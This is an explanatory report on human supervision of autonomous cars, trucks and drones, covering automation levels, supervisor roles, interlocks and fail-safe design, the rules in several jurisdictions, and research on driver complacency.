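# Human supervision of autonomous vehicles and drones, and whether hardware can enforce it

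## Levels of automation, kinds of supervisor and what an interlock is

An autonomous vehicle is a car, lorry or bus that steers, brakes and accelerates under computer control. A drone is an aircraft with no pilot on board. Both usually have a supervisor, a person who watches the machine or stands ready to intervene, whether from the driver's seat, an office or the edge of a field. Many laws require a supervisor. Because supervisors get distracted and radio links drop, some engineers and lawmakers want an interlock, a device that stops the machine from running without its supervisor.

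### Who must watch the road

Most of the vocabulary for road vehicles comes from SAE International, an association of engineers that writes technical standards. Its *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) sorts driving automation into six levels, from Level 0 (none) to Level 5 (a car that can drive itself anywhere). The levels are easiest to understand by asking who has to watch the road, and the answer is different for each of Levels 2, 3 and 4.

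At Level 2, the car steers and controls its speed, but the driver must watch constantly for hazards and for mistakes by the automation. Ford's BlueCruise, a Level 2 system, keeps the car in its lane and at a distance from the vehicle in front on certain motorways while the driver's hands are off the wheel. The NTSB, which investigates accidents in the US, reports in *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) that the owner's manual still makes the driver responsible for watching the road "at all times". Koopman's *Level 2 Automated Vehicle Safety* points out that a Level 2 system does not have to give any warning before it fails, so the driver has to spot the problem unaided.

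At Level 3 the car monitors the road, and the driver may look away but must drive again on request. ISO/SAE's *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems* (2021) gives the example of heavy traffic on a motorway. A driver could read in the jam and take the wheel back when the traffic clears. The driver gets some notice before the handover, which CleanTechnica's *SAE Clarifies Autonomous Driving Levels* (2021) identifies as a main difference from Level 2. If the driver never responds, the car may use a crude fallback, such as stopping in its lane.

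At Level 4, nobody in the car has to supervise the driving. The system does all the driving within set conditions, such as a mapped city centre, and must be able to bring the car to a safe stop without human help. Waymo's robotaxis in American cities work this way.

An SAE level applies to whichever feature is switched on at the moment, so one car can be at Level 2 on the motorway and at Level 0 in the side street after it. The level also describes the role the designers intended for the person, not what the person is actually doing. SAE International still counts someone who ignores the road with cruise control on as the driver, so a "Level 2" label is no evidence that anyone is watching. Koopman argues that a Level 4 test car with an employee at the wheel and a Level 2 car with its owner at the wheel look much the same in practice, and that the difference is "essentially in the mind of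 the manufacturer".

### The people who supervise

A **driver** sees the road directly and has the wheel and pedals within reach. Takeover time is the time from a warning or a visible hazard to the driver's first effective control action. At Level 2 the driver must act at once. Koopman puts the best-case human response at a fraction of a second, but responding to a confusing situation that needs thought can take tens of seconds. Level 3 allows the driver more time. Bloomfield, Fletcher and Khlaaf, in *Considering human/machine interactions*, cite research suggesting that eight to ten seconds is enough for a driver to take over comfortably.

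A **safety operator** is someone a company employs to sit in an automated vehicle, usually during testing, and take over or stop it. The operator sees what a driver sees, normally has a driver's controls, and is under the same time pressure, because a prototype's faults occur without warning. Bloomfield and colleagues call the operator the last layer of defence against the vehicle's errors.

A **remote assistant** sits in an office and sends a driverless car advice while the car keeps driving itself. At Waymo, the assistants look at camera feeds and sensor data and supply context that the car's software then weighs, according to the newsletter Changing Lanes. They do not watch the cars continuously. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) explains that they answer requests from the car, and that the software can reject their suggestions. About 70 assistants were on duty at any time in February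 2026 for a fleet of 3,000, or one for every 43 cars, too few to give each car a driver's attention. Only a US-based team that handles crashes and other incidents could move a stopped car, The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026) reports. A US senator's inquiry, Office of Senator Edward J. Markey's *Remote Back Seat Operators*, found no research or federal standard on how fast a remote assistant must answer. Several companies told the inquiry that a car that cannot get a timely answer will typically pull off the road.

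A **remote driver** steers and controls speed from outside the vehicle. A 2022 definition from the British standards body BSI (2023) says this person performs the driving task in real time, out of sight of the vehicle, and has authority to overrule the automated system. The remote driver needs a driver's reactions but sees the road on a delayed camera feed sent over a network. Markey's office cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. In that time, a car travels about 1.3 metres at 10 miles per hour and more than 9 metres at 70. Tesla told the inquiry that its staff can drive a car remotely at up to 10 miles per hour. The Chinese companies Baidu and WeRide also use remote driving, according to Changing Lanes.

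A **remote pilot** is the person responsible for a drone's flight and able to command it from the ground. When the drone is within sight, the pilot can watch it and the sky around it. In flight beyond visual line of sight, where the pilot cannot see the aircraft directly, the pilot has a map, some instrument readings and perhaps a video picture, all sent by radio. The commands range from moving a joystick to pressing a button that sends the drone home or makes it land. The pilot may have only a second or two to use them when the drone is close to a building, but often has much longer when it is high over empty country.

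### Noticing, deciding and acting

Any supervisor has to notice that something is wrong, decide what to do about it, and carry out the decision in time. Bloomfield and colleagues describe how safety operators can fail at each step. People are bad at continuous monitoring. They come to expect false alarms, because real emergencies are rare. When they step in, they may no longer have a clear picture of the traffic around them.

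A supervising driver failed to notice a hazard in a February 2024 crash in San Antonio, Texas. A Ford running on BlueCruise hit a stationary Honda at 74.7 miles per hour and killed the Honda's driver. The Ford's driver, the supervisor required by law, was in the driver's seat with a working brake pedal, but neither the driver nor the car braked. The NTSB concluded that the driver had failed to respond because of distraction, probably by the navigation screen.

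A person can make the wrong decision even when the machine itself refers the problem to them. Markey's office describes a Waymo car that illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign out after a remote assistant gave the car incorrect information. It is unclear whether the assistant misjudged the scene or was looking at an out-of-date picture.

The last step, acting, can be physically impossible. Koopman's examples are a sudden swerve or a burst of acceleration too fast for an ordinary driver to correct. A remote supervisor also faces link loss, when the connection to the machine fails and even a good decision cannot reach it.

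A rule that says only "there shall be a supervisor" does not guarantee any of the three steps.

### Interlocks, safe states and failing safe

The US Code of Federal Regulations' *Performance Standards for Microwave and Radio Frequency Emitting Products* defines a safety interlock as a device that prevents a microwave oven from generating microwaves when somebody could reach inside. Every oven must have at least two, and one of them must be placed where neither a finger nor a straight object 10 centimetres long can operate it. No single broken component may disable both. If an interlock fails, a monitor must shut the oven down until somebody repairs it.

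The FDA, which enforces the standard, lists on its *Microwave Ovens* page a notice to industry about an oven that ran with its door open because of a loose connector. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, in which one fault disables two protections that were meant to be independent.

Britain's nuclear regulator, ONR, complains of considerable inconsistency in how plants use "interlock" and related terms. Its own working definition covers only the start of an action. The interlock blocks the action until the right conditions hold, then plays no further part until the next request. That is too narrow for supervision, because a driver who was wide awake when the trip began may be asleep an hour later. This report therefore uses the term more broadly, to mean a device that prevents a machine from starting *or continuing* unless a stated condition holds. The oven's door switch fits this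 broader definition because it also works during cooking.

A machine that may not continue needs a safe state, which is the condition it should reach when something fails. For the oven, this is "off". For a car, it is something like being stopped off the road, which the automated-driving industry calls the minimal risk condition, and the car needs working brakes, steering and sensors to get there. A drone in the air can't safely be switched off. It has to come down, under control or not, on whatever is below. It is therefore much easier to stop a machine from starting than to stop it from continuing, because a machine that hasn't started, such as a parked car, is already in its safe state.

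A fail-safe design reaches a safe state by itself when it loses power or signal. The definition in *Fail-Safe Design of Process Control Loops* (2006), an engineering standard from Los Alamos National Laboratory (LANL), also requires the system to stay safe afterwards. IEEE's *Fail-safe Systems* traces the idea to railway signals of the late nineteenth century, which showed "stop" when a wire broke.

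ONR cautions that it is very difficult to make every possible failure safe, so designers normally plan for the most likely failures and for loss of power. It also cautions that a device fails safe only with respect to a particular hazard. Its example is a seat-belt buckle designed so that it tends to jam shut when it fails, which is safe in a collision but dangerous if the car then catches fire. Similarly, a car that halts whenever it loses its supervisor avoids driving on unsupervised, but a stationary car can be hit. In San Antonio, the Ford hit the Honda while it was standing still in the centre lane of a motorway.

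### How much of an interlock is hardware

A hardware interlock blocks a machine through separate physical parts, without depending on the machine's main software. The category is not clear-cut, because an interlock has to sense a condition, judge whether it holds, and block the machine, and each of these steps can be more or less physical. In the simplest kind of door switch, the three steps are nearly the same event, since opening the door separates a contact and stops the current.

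BlueCruise is at the other end. Its driver monitoring system uses a camera on the steering column to film the driver's eyes and head. The camera is hardware, but software judges whether the driver is attentive. In the version the NTSB examined, the system gave its first alert after the driver had looked away from the road continuously for more than five seconds, and a forward glance of 0.2 seconds reset the clock. A driver could in principle repeat that cycle indefinitely without triggering an alert, while looking at the road about 4% of the time.

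Something close to this happened in San Antonio. In the last five seconds before impact, the driver looked ahead three times, for a total of at most 0.4 seconds. The software rated the driver attentive throughout, with medium to high confidence, and gave no alert. The camera captured enough for investigators to reconstruct the glances afterwards. The failure was in the rule the software used to judge attention from those glances, so a better camera would not have fixed it.

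ONR is concerned about complicated software, where the faults are design mistakes that periodic tests do not reveal. It considers a program that compares one temperature reading with a fixed limit hardly complex at all. Engineers can test a simple hard-wired circuit thoroughly and know fairly well how often it fails, which is one reason for keeping safety circuits separate. But a separate circuit still depends on the signal it receives. If a relay with its own wiring cuts the power whenever a camera system reports an inattentive driver, even a very reliable relay will do nothing when the camera system wrongly passes a driver as attentive.

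### Presence, attention and the power to stop

What an interlock can achieve depends heavily on which condition it enforces, and "the machine has a supervisor" might mean any of three.

The supervisor might have to be *present*. A switch in the seat or belt buckle, or a login at a remote desk, can detect this. Because presence is a physical fact, an interlock for it can be almost as simple as the oven's, though a heavy bag may fool a seat switch.

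An interlock might require the supervisor to be *attentive*. No switch can sense attention, so the device has to infer it from the supervisor's eyes, head and hands. That inference requires judgement, which software provides in current cars. Koopman argues that Level 2 cars should have such an interlock anyway, to prevent the automation from running when the driver is not paying enough attention.

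The condition might instead be that the supervisor's *stop command* works. This depends on the machine and its link, so the machine can check it without any information about the person, for example by testing the brakes before departure and exchanging a regular signal with the remote desk. A successful check proves that a stop command would get through, but not that anyone is there to give it.

In real cases, a supervisor may meet some of these conditions but not others. The San Antonio driver was present and had working brakes but was not attentive. A Waymo assistant may be at the desk and concentrating on the question on the screen but have no direct control over the car.

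The first question is whether a device whose blocking action does not depend on the main software can prevent a car or drone from starting, or bring it to a safe state, when its supervisor is absent, inattentive or unable to stop it. The second is whether supervisors who are present, attentive and able to stop the machine prevent enough accidents to justify the trouble.

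## Where the law requires a human supervisor, and why

Until recently, traffic law was written for vehicles with human drivers. The 1968 Vienna Convention on Road Traffic, a treaty that binds most of Europe but not the United States, requires that every moving vehicle "shall have a driver". Since July 2022, an amendment has let a country count an automated driving system as meeting that requirement, as long as the country has its own laws on how such systems operate. Laws now differ among the treaty countries and among US states, each of which decides who or what may drive. Some require a person in the vehicle, some accept a remote supervisor, and others require only that a company be responsible for what the vehicle does.

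### The rules on the road

The first five rows of the table cover vehicles that carry passengers or goods without a conventional driver. The last row covers Level 3 systems, mostly in private cars.

| Rules | Must a person be aboard? | Remote staff | Must anyone watch continuously? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | Only in the first phase of testing | Required once the driver's seat is empty | Only the safety operator in the first phase |
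| Texas | No | Emergency services must be able to reach the company | No |
| Germany | No, within an approved area | Required, with power to switch the vehicle off | No |
| United Kingdom (not yet fully in force) | Depends on the vehicle's authorisation | A licensed operator must handle problems if nobody aboard is in charge | No |
| China | Usually | Allowed for some taxis, at least one person per three cars | A remote supervisor may divide attention among three cars |
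| UN Regulation No. 157 | Yes, in the driver's seat | No role | No, but the driver must be ready to take over |

California's rules are the most detailed, and the state rewrote them in 2026. On 28 April, its Department of Motor Vehicles announced that companies could apply to test and run heavy driverless trucks, which it had previously kept off the roads (California DMV, *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*, 2026). A company must first test with a safety operator in the driver's seat, then test with the seat empty, and only then apply to run a commercial service.

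California DMV's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* requires a safety operator for at least 10,000 miles of automated driving in a slow shuttle, 50,000 in an ordinary car and 500,000 in a truck of more than 10,000 pounds (about 4.5 tonnes). Up to 400,000 of the truck's miles may be in other states. The truck's developer must then complete another 500,000 miles with nobody in the driver's seat before deploying it, according to the California State Assembly briefing *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026). Driverless trucks may not carry some loads, including hazardous materials, bulk liquids and oversized cargo.

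When no one is in the driver's seat, California's requirements apply to the remote staff instead. The company must continuously monitor the vehicle's status and communication link over a redundant network. Its remote assistants must hold a driving licence, which may be foreign, and be able to immobilise the vehicle. The company must tell the DMV how it decides how many assistants to have on duty, but the California DMV rules on remote assistance set no minimum.

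A remote assistant in California must have a working stop command but does not have to be watching when the vehicle needs to stop. The rules require only that the assistant be able to bring the vehicle to a controlled stop "in its current travel path", which on a motorway could leave a truck standing in a live lane. The state relies on the vehicle to make any safer stop, and the company must describe how the vehicle reaches a minimal risk condition on its own, including when the network fails.

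The DMV can now also require a company to put a safety operator or other staff member back in its vehicles, or restrict its fleet's size, area or hours. Under the old rules it could only suspend or revoke a permit, a power it used sparingly, according to the California State Assembly briefing. Robotaxi companies need separate approval from the state's utilities commission, whose requirements the new rules leave unchanged, as the law firm Covington (2026) notes.

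Texas law is much less demanding and does not require anyone to watch an automated vehicle, from inside or outside. A 2017 law allows automated vehicles on the road with no human aboard and treats the owner of the driving system as the operator when the vehicle breaks a traffic law. A second law, passed in 2025, requires state authorisation for commercial services without a human driver. The company must certify, among other things, that the vehicle can reach a minimal risk condition if its driving system fails, and must give emergency services a plan for dealing with the vehicle and contacting the company's staff.

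Germany's 2021 law on autonomous driving requires every Level 4 vehicle to have a technical supervisor, a person who can remotely switch the vehicle off and approve manoeuvres. For example, if a delivery van blocks the lane and an automated shuttle can pass it only by crossing a solid line, the shuttle stops, proposes the manoeuvre, and waits for the supervisor to assess the scene and approve it. The supervisor must respond when the vehicle signals but does not have to watch it between signals.

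German law also requires the vehicle to bring itself to a minimal risk condition if the radio link to its technical supervisor breaks. Of all these rules, this one comes closest to an interlock, because the vehicle may not continue without the link. However, a working link does not prove that the supervisor is at the desk, and the rule does not require separate hardware to stop the vehicle.

Under the United Kingdom's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, a vehicle travels autonomously only if no individual is monitoring it or its surroundings with a view to immediate intervention, so a car that needs constant watching to be safe does not qualify as self-driving. The Act provides two arrangements for vehicles that do qualify. In one, a "user-in-charge" sits where they can drive, is immune from prosecution for the way the car drives itself, and must take over when the car gives a valid warning. In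 the other, nobody aboard has that role, and a licensed operator must detect and deal with problems during the journey. The government plans to bring the whole Act into force in the second half of 2027, and it announced in 2025 that pilot passenger services could begin from spring 2026. For ordinary trials, the government's code of practice still calls for a driver or operator, inside or outside the vehicle, who is ready to take control.

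China has no national statute on driverless vehicles. The Ministry of Transport's trial guidelines of December 2023 require automated buses to carry a safety operator, trucks to carry one "in principle", and taxis to carry one unless they are fully autonomous. Fully autonomous taxis may use remote supervisors in designated areas if the city government agrees and there is at least one supervisor for every three cars. China is the only one of these jurisdictions with a numerical staffing ratio. Waymo's one assistant for every 43 cars would fall far short of it, though Waymo's assistants only answer requests.

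UN Regulation No. 157, which European countries and Japan apply, covers Level 3 systems that keep a car in its lane. The driver must stay belted in the driver's seat. If the driver ignores a request to take over, the car begins to stop itself, no sooner than ten seconds after the request. A broader draft UN regulation would also cover vehicles with no driver. A UN working party approved it in January 2026 and sent it to its parent body for a vote that June. The draft relies mainly on the manufacturer's safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the vehicle is safe enough, and on audits of how the company manages safety.

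### A car with no steering wheel

California's power to order a safety operator back into a car is useful only if the car has controls the operator can use. The Cybercab, a robotaxi that Tesla put into commercial service in Austin, Texas, on 3 September 2026, has no permanently attached steering wheel, brake pedal, accelerator or mirrors. That day, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) opened an audit of the car. NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026) says that Tesla had deployed only a small number of Cybercabs by then, and estimates that the audit covers 1,000.

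The audit concerns paperwork that matters for supervision. American regulators do not approve a car before it goes on sale. The manufacturer certifies that it meets the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards, and NHTSA can check afterwards. Several standards were written when every car had a driver, and the brake standard requires a foot control. A company whose car has no pedals can petition NHTSA for an exemption. Amazon's robotaxi company Zoox did so and won approval in July 2026 (Stan, 2026, *Tesla self-certified the Cybercab. NHTSA is now investigating*). Tesla certified the Cybercab itself and maintains that the federal rules on manual controls do not apply to it (DaSilva, 2026, *Tesla Officially Launches Cybercab And Is Immediately Hit With NHTSA Safety Probe*).

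NHTSA is examining how far Tesla's certification depended on that reading. In mid-September it ordered the company to answer questions under oath, with $139 million at stake (Lambert, 2026, *NHTSA orders Tesla to prove its Cybercab is legal to sell*). It asked, among other things, whether a human driver can operate the car at all (Scott, 2026, *NHTSA Presses Tesla*). The answers were due on 30 October, and Tesla was aiming to deliver the first cars to customers by the end of the year (EconoTimes, 2026, *U.S. Safety Agency Sets Oct. 30 Deadline for Tesla Cybercab Answers*). Tesla answered the 21 questions, but the public version of its reply contains no information (Rivers, 2026, *Tesla Swears Cybercab Meets Federal Safety Standards*), so outsiders cannot assess its reasoning.

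NHTSA is also rewriting the standards. It has begun eight sets of changes in the past year, including one on brake pedals, but the existing standards stay in force until it finishes, according to Xinhua's *U.S. regulator opens probe into Tesla Cybercab self-certification* (2026). The dispute may therefore end with a rule that allows cars without pedals, whatever NHTSA decides about the first thousand cars.

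A passenger in a car without controls can still notice a hazard and decide what the car should do, but cannot take the last of the supervisor's three steps, which is to steer or brake. NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026) records a petition, which the agency is still evaluating, alleging that Tesla's robotaxis drive too fast past schools. A safety operator could brake a robotaxi built from an ordinary Model Y, but only the software or someone outside the car could slow a Cybercab without controls.

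The design also makes it hard to meet California's testing rules. The California DMV defines a driver's seat as a position from which a person can drive, and a Cybercab without controls does not have one. On a plain reading, Tesla would have to fit temporary controls to complete the 50,000 miles with a safety operator in the car. It would also have to certify that the car meets the federal standards or produce an exemption, so the outcome of the NHTSA audit could determine whether the Cybercab can operate in California.

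One advantage of leaving the controls out of a car is that its maker can't count a bored or sleeping person as a safeguard, and has to show that the automation and the remote staff are good enough by themselves. This helps only if somebody outside the company checks the demonstration.

### From one pilot per drone to one coordinator for several

American drone law initially required much stricter supervision. Part 107, the federal rules that have governed most commercial flights by drones under 55 pounds (25 kilograms) since 2016, requires a remote pilot in command. The pilot must hold a certificate from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), is directly responsible for the flight, and must be able to direct the drone so that it obeys the rules. Software may fly the route, but the pilot must be able to change it.

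The remote pilot, or an observer working with the pilot, must also keep the drone in sight throughout the flight without binoculars or a camera feed. They must see it well enough to know where it is and which way it is heading, and must look out for other aircraft. One person may not act as remote pilot for two drones at once. A company needs the FAA's permission to do any of this differently, usually as a waiver for a particular kind of operation.

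These duties suit a photographer filming a roof but not a company delivering parcels across a city, which would need a chain of observers along every route. In August 2025 the FAA proposed new rules, Part 108, for routine flight beyond visual line of sight. They would cover drones weighing up to 1,320 pounds (about 600 kilograms), normally flying no more than 400 feet above the ground.

Under Part 108, flights would have no remote pilot in command. Responsibility would rest with the operator, the company or other organisation that runs the flights. The operator would appoint an operations supervisor to oversee the whole operation and its staff, and flight coordinators to follow the flights and intervene when necessary. Neither would need an FAA pilot's certificate. A flight coordinator could look after several drones at once, because the aircraft would largely fly themselves and the coordinator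 would choose from a small set of commands, such as changing the route or landing.

Like California's rules for driverless cars, the FAA's proposed Part 108 keeps a person on duty with the power to intervene but no longer requires them to watch one machine the whole time. As of 3 December 2026, the White House was still reviewing the final version, so Part 107 and individual permissions continued to apply.

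The European Union sorts drone flights by risk. Low-risk flights, such as those of a light camera drone within the pilot's sight, need no prior permission. For riskier flights, including most beyond visual line of sight, the operator normally has to assess the danger to people on the ground and to other aircraft, and get authorisation from the national authority. The highest-risk category, which includes carrying passengers, requires certification like that for crewed aircraft.

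EU law requires a remote pilot whose drone flies automatically to monitor its course and remain able to change it at any time. The law calls a flight "autonomous" only if the pilot cannot intervene, and it bars such flights from the low-risk category. An operator could in principle get permission for an autonomous flight in the higher-risk categories, but only by convincing the authority that the flight is safe without a person able to intervene.

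### Airliners and weapons

Airliners fly on autopilot for most of a journey, but US airline rules require at least two pilots in the cockpit, as do European rules for passenger jets. Manufacturers have been interested in letting one pilot rest during the cruise while the other flies alone, and eventually in having a single pilot for the whole flight. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency commissioned a study of both ideas, which concluded in 2025 that today's cockpits could not be shown to be as safe with one pilot as with two.

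The study's reasons also apply to cars. When one pilot is alone at the controls, nobody checks that pilot's mistakes or notices if the pilot falls ill or asleep. A pilot who has just woken up may also think slowly for some time. Without a second pilot to monitor the first, some device has to detect whether the remaining pilot is fit to fly, which is much the same problem as detecting whether a driver is attentive.

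The January 2023 version of the US Defense Department's Directive 3000.09 requires designers of autonomous weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not require a person to approve each target or to watch the weapon while it operates, and it defines an autonomous weapon as one that can select and attack targets "without further intervention by an operator". The required judgement may therefore come well before the attack, when a commander decides where and when to switch the weapon on. Senior officials must review most such weapons before development and again before use.

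### Why lawmakers want a person

The most common argument for requiring a human supervisor is that the machine will meet a situation its designers did not prepare it for. In San Francisco on 2 October 2023, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a robotaxi run by Cruise, a General Motors company. The robotaxi stopped, then moved off and dragged her 20 feet (about six metres). A safety operator who had seen her fall could have kept the car stopped. According to the California State Assembly briefing, the DMV revoked Cruise's permit after claims that the company had misrepresented the crash by pausing the video before the dragging.

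This argument is strong when there is time to think, but much weaker in a sudden failure. In October 2021, a Pony.ai test car hit a road divider and a sign in California. NHTSA found that small rounding errors had made the software misjudge the car's location and shut down the driving system, and that the crash followed within 2.5 seconds. A comfortable takeover requires eight to ten seconds. A safety operator watching the road with hands near the wheel might have prevented the crash, but someone reading a message probably would not have. Even so, the DMV required a safety driver when it let Pony.ai drive again in late 2022.

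The law also needs someone to hold responsible. A police officer can ticket a speeding driver, and a driver who gets enough tickets loses their licence. Since 2026, California police have been able to send the manufacturer of a driverless car a notice of noncompliance. According to the California State Assembly briefing, these notices carry no specified penalty, and it is unclear what the DMV will do with them.

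A human supervisor gives the law someone to hold responsible, sometimes unfairly. After an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, prosecutors charged the safety operator but not the company. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for a system they had little control over. Texas and the United Kingdom instead make a company responsible for the driving. If the company can pay for the damage and can lose its permit, accountability alone is little reason to have a person in the vehicle.

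Recovering stuck vehicles is a more modest task, but there is good evidence that somebody has to do it. During a power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025, Waymo's cars stopped for two minutes or more 1,593 times. Emergency dispatchers called the company 31 times to get cars moved, and one of those calls spent 53 minutes on hold. A safety operator in each car could have driven it to the kerb quickly, but California chose a remedy that needs fewer staff and doesn't require anyone to watch the cars before they get stuck. Since July 2026, companies have had to answer emergency services within 30 seconds and have staff who can immobilise a car or get it moved.

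The law usually requires a human supervisor for a drone so that it avoids other aircraft. A pilot in a cockpit must watch for other aircraft and keep clear of them, but a drone has nobody on board to do this. Part 107 therefore requires the drone to stay close enough for a person on the ground to see both it and any approaching aeroplane. Part 108, as proposed in 2025, would replace that person with equipment. Drones would have to give way to any aircraft that broadcasts its position electronically, but in many places would have priority over aircraft that do not. Pilots' groups objected because some small aircraft do not broadcast their position. The dispute is about whether sensors can replace a person watching. If they can detect every kind of aircraft, the case for keeping the drone within a person's sight mostly disappears.

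Protecting jobs is another reason to require a supervisor, and it does not depend on how well the supervisor performs. A rule that puts a paid person in the seat achieves this aim even if that person never prevents an accident, but a rule with the same wording may fail completely as a safety measure. Both aims often appear in the debate about trucks.

### A person in every truck

The Teamsters, a union that represents many American truck drivers, want a trained person in every automated heavy truck. In 2023 the California legislature passed a bill to require one, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it (Mishra, 2026). Newsom called the bill unnecessary because the DMV already had the power to regulate the trucks, and he vetoed a similar bill in 2024. The DMV then wrote rules that allow trucks with nobody aboard. Teamsters California (2026) announced on 5 August that it was suing the DMV over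 the rules, accusing the agency of circumventing its legal obligations. *Teamsters sue California over self-driving truck rules* (DiFeliciantonio, 2026) describes a suit against several state agencies.

The union presents the lawsuit mainly as a matter of public safety. A fully loaded American truck can weigh 80,000 pounds, about 36 tonnes, so it needs a long distance to stop and does great damage if it doesn't stop in time. Drivers also have other duties, such as checking the load and talking to police at an accident. When a truck breaks down, federal rules give its driver ten minutes to put out warning triangles or flares. The truck developer Aurora asked the federal regulator to accept flashing lights on the cab instead. The regulator refused in late 2024 but granted a temporary waiver in October 2025.

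The union's other argument is that the new rules could eventually put about 400,000 people out of work (Bonk, 2026, *The California Teamsters union is suing the state over self-driving trucks*). CarScoops' *Teamsters Sue California Claiming Driverless Semis Threaten 200,000 Jobs* (2026) gives half that number. Both figures are better read as estimates of how many jobs are exposed than as forecasts, because nobody knows how fast the trucks will spread.

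Opinion polls give the union some support. The California State Assembly briefing cites a 2026 survey by Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, a campaign group, in which 85% of Americans were concerned about driverless trucks and 54% were very concerned. But 61% of those surveyed about driverless vehicles said minimum government safety requirements would address their concerns, and those requirements need not include a person in the cab.

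Developers reply that requiring a human adds a great deal of cost and little safety. The American Transportation Research Institute, which the trucking industry funds, estimates that drivers' pay and benefits make up roughly two-fifths of the cost of running an American truck. Federal rules also limit a truck driver to 11 hours of driving within a 14-hour shift. If the person in an automated truck counts as its driver, the truck has to stop when the shift ends, and its owner loses much of the benefit of a truck that can drive without rest.

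*Teamsters built union on innovation but now they're suing to stop it* (2026), an article from the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, criticises the lawsuit and calls the union's course obstructionist. The developer Kodiak welcomed the California rules, telling Transport Topics that they provide clarity while maintaining oversight (*California Clears Way for Heavy-Duty Autonomous Trucks*).

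The claim about safety is probably right for a supervisor who has nothing to do for weeks, since people are poor at watching a machine that rarely fails. It is less convincing for a new system whose faults nobody has yet found, which is why California's own rules require safety operators during early testing. Driverless heavy trucks have also covered far fewer miles than robotaxis, so a good safety record for robotaxis is not enough to show that driverless trucks are safe.

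The lawsuit has not stopped the testing. Lockridge (2026) reports in *Autonomous Truck Testing Moves Ahead in California as Teamsters Challenge Rules* that by mid-August 2026 Aurora and Kodiak were among the first companies approved to test heavy trucks in California. The DMV's rules require each developer's trucks to have a safety operator for at least 100,000 miles on California roads, so for now the union and the developers are arguing about what happens after that.

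A law that requires a person in the truck may not require that person to supervise the driving. Aurora began driverless deliveries in Texas in spring 2025, and within weeks put a person back in the driver's seat at the request of the truck's manufacturer, Paccar. Aurora maintained that safe operation did not require an observer, and that its software remained responsible for all the driving, including pulling over in an emergency. That observer would have satisfied a law that required only a person in the cab.

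## Supervising from the driver's seat

People are bad at supervising an automated car from the driver's seat, even though it should be the easiest place to do it, with a direct view of the road and a foot near the brake. They also tend to get worse at it as the automation improves. By 1983, a psychologist had explained most of the reasons, from work on industrial plants and aircraft cockpits.

### Why reliable automation is hard to watch

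In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) pointed out that designers who try to eliminate the human operator still leave the operator the tasks they don't know how to automate. The operator then has to watch the machine and take over when it fails. She argued that automation makes people worse at both.

Vigilance, the ability to keep looking out for a rare event, declines quickly. Bainbridge drew on experiments published by Norman Mackworth in 1950, in which people watched a pointer tick round a dial and had to report an occasional double jump. She concluded that even a highly motivated person can't keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little is happening. An automatic alarm therefore has to do the monitoring, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm stops working. Some plants made operators keep a log to hold their attention, but people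 can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

Taking over is difficult because skills fade without practice, and the operator needs them most when something has already gone wrong. The operator also needs to know what the process has been doing. Bainbridge described plant operators who came to the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to learn this, whereas a driver who looks up from a phone may have two seconds to understand the situation.

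Bainbridge thought that failures that develop within seconds needed a reliable automatic response. If engineers couldn't provide one and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, she thought they shouldn't build the plant. A Level 2 car often relies on the driver to handle this kind of failure.

In a hypothetical example from Koopman, a car stops at only half of all stop signs, so its driver is ready to brake at every one. If the car has instead stopped at 999 in a row, hardly anyone will be ready when it drives through the thousandth. Researchers call this automation complacency. It can be specific to certain situations, so a driver may watch closely at the motorway exits where the car struggles but pay no attention at traffic lights, which it has always handled well.

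Bloomfield and colleagues describe an additional problem for test drivers. When an operator catches a fault, engineers fix it, so the faults that people notice easily disappear first, and those that remain are increasingly the ones people find hard to catch. Telling operators to try harder may not help much. They cite a health care case study in which people remained prone to automation-induced errors even when they stayed vigilant, followed the instructions and said they did not trust the system.

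*The ironies of human factors* (2025), which looks back at Bainbridge's work, takes a more favourable view of the human supervisor. It argues that specialists too often treat the variability of human performance as a liability to be controlled, when few of their own solutions would work without it. People can improvise in situations that nobody wrote a procedure for. This is a good reason to want a person in the car, but it only helps if that person is watching the road.

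### How drivers change over a month

In a study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that American insurers fund, ten people spent four weeks driving a Volvo S90 with a Level 2 system called Pilot Assist. After a month, the drivers were more than twice as likely to show signs of disengagement when using Pilot Assist as they had been at the start, according to *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation*. They were also more than 12 times as likely to take both hands off the wheel as when they drove manually.

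In *Rinse and repeat* (2024), Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues used the same method with 29 drivers in three groups. Analysts watched video of motorway driving and recorded when each driver was handling a phone, eating, adjusting the car's controls or doing something similar. In two of the groups, drivers using Pilot Assist were more likely to be distracted or to have both hands off the wheel in the second fortnight than in the first. The third group's behaviour did not change over the month, but only because its members were distracted from the beginning, for more than 30% of the time they had Pilot Assist on (IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems*).

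It is unclear why the third group was different. Volvo had updated the software by then, and the researchers' training had stressed the system's benefits, whereas the earlier groups heard more about its limits. The third group may also have contained keener phone users, since its members held a phone for 9% of all recorded driving, compared with 2% or less in the other groups. Drivers also chose when to switch Pilot Assist on, and some may have used it on easy stretches where they would have felt free to pick up a phone anyway. The twelvefold increase in hands-off driving starts from a very small base, because drivers in all three groups had both hands off the wheel for less than 1% of the recorded time. Still, all three groups were more distracted with the automation on than when driving manually, as one would expect from Bainbridge's argument.

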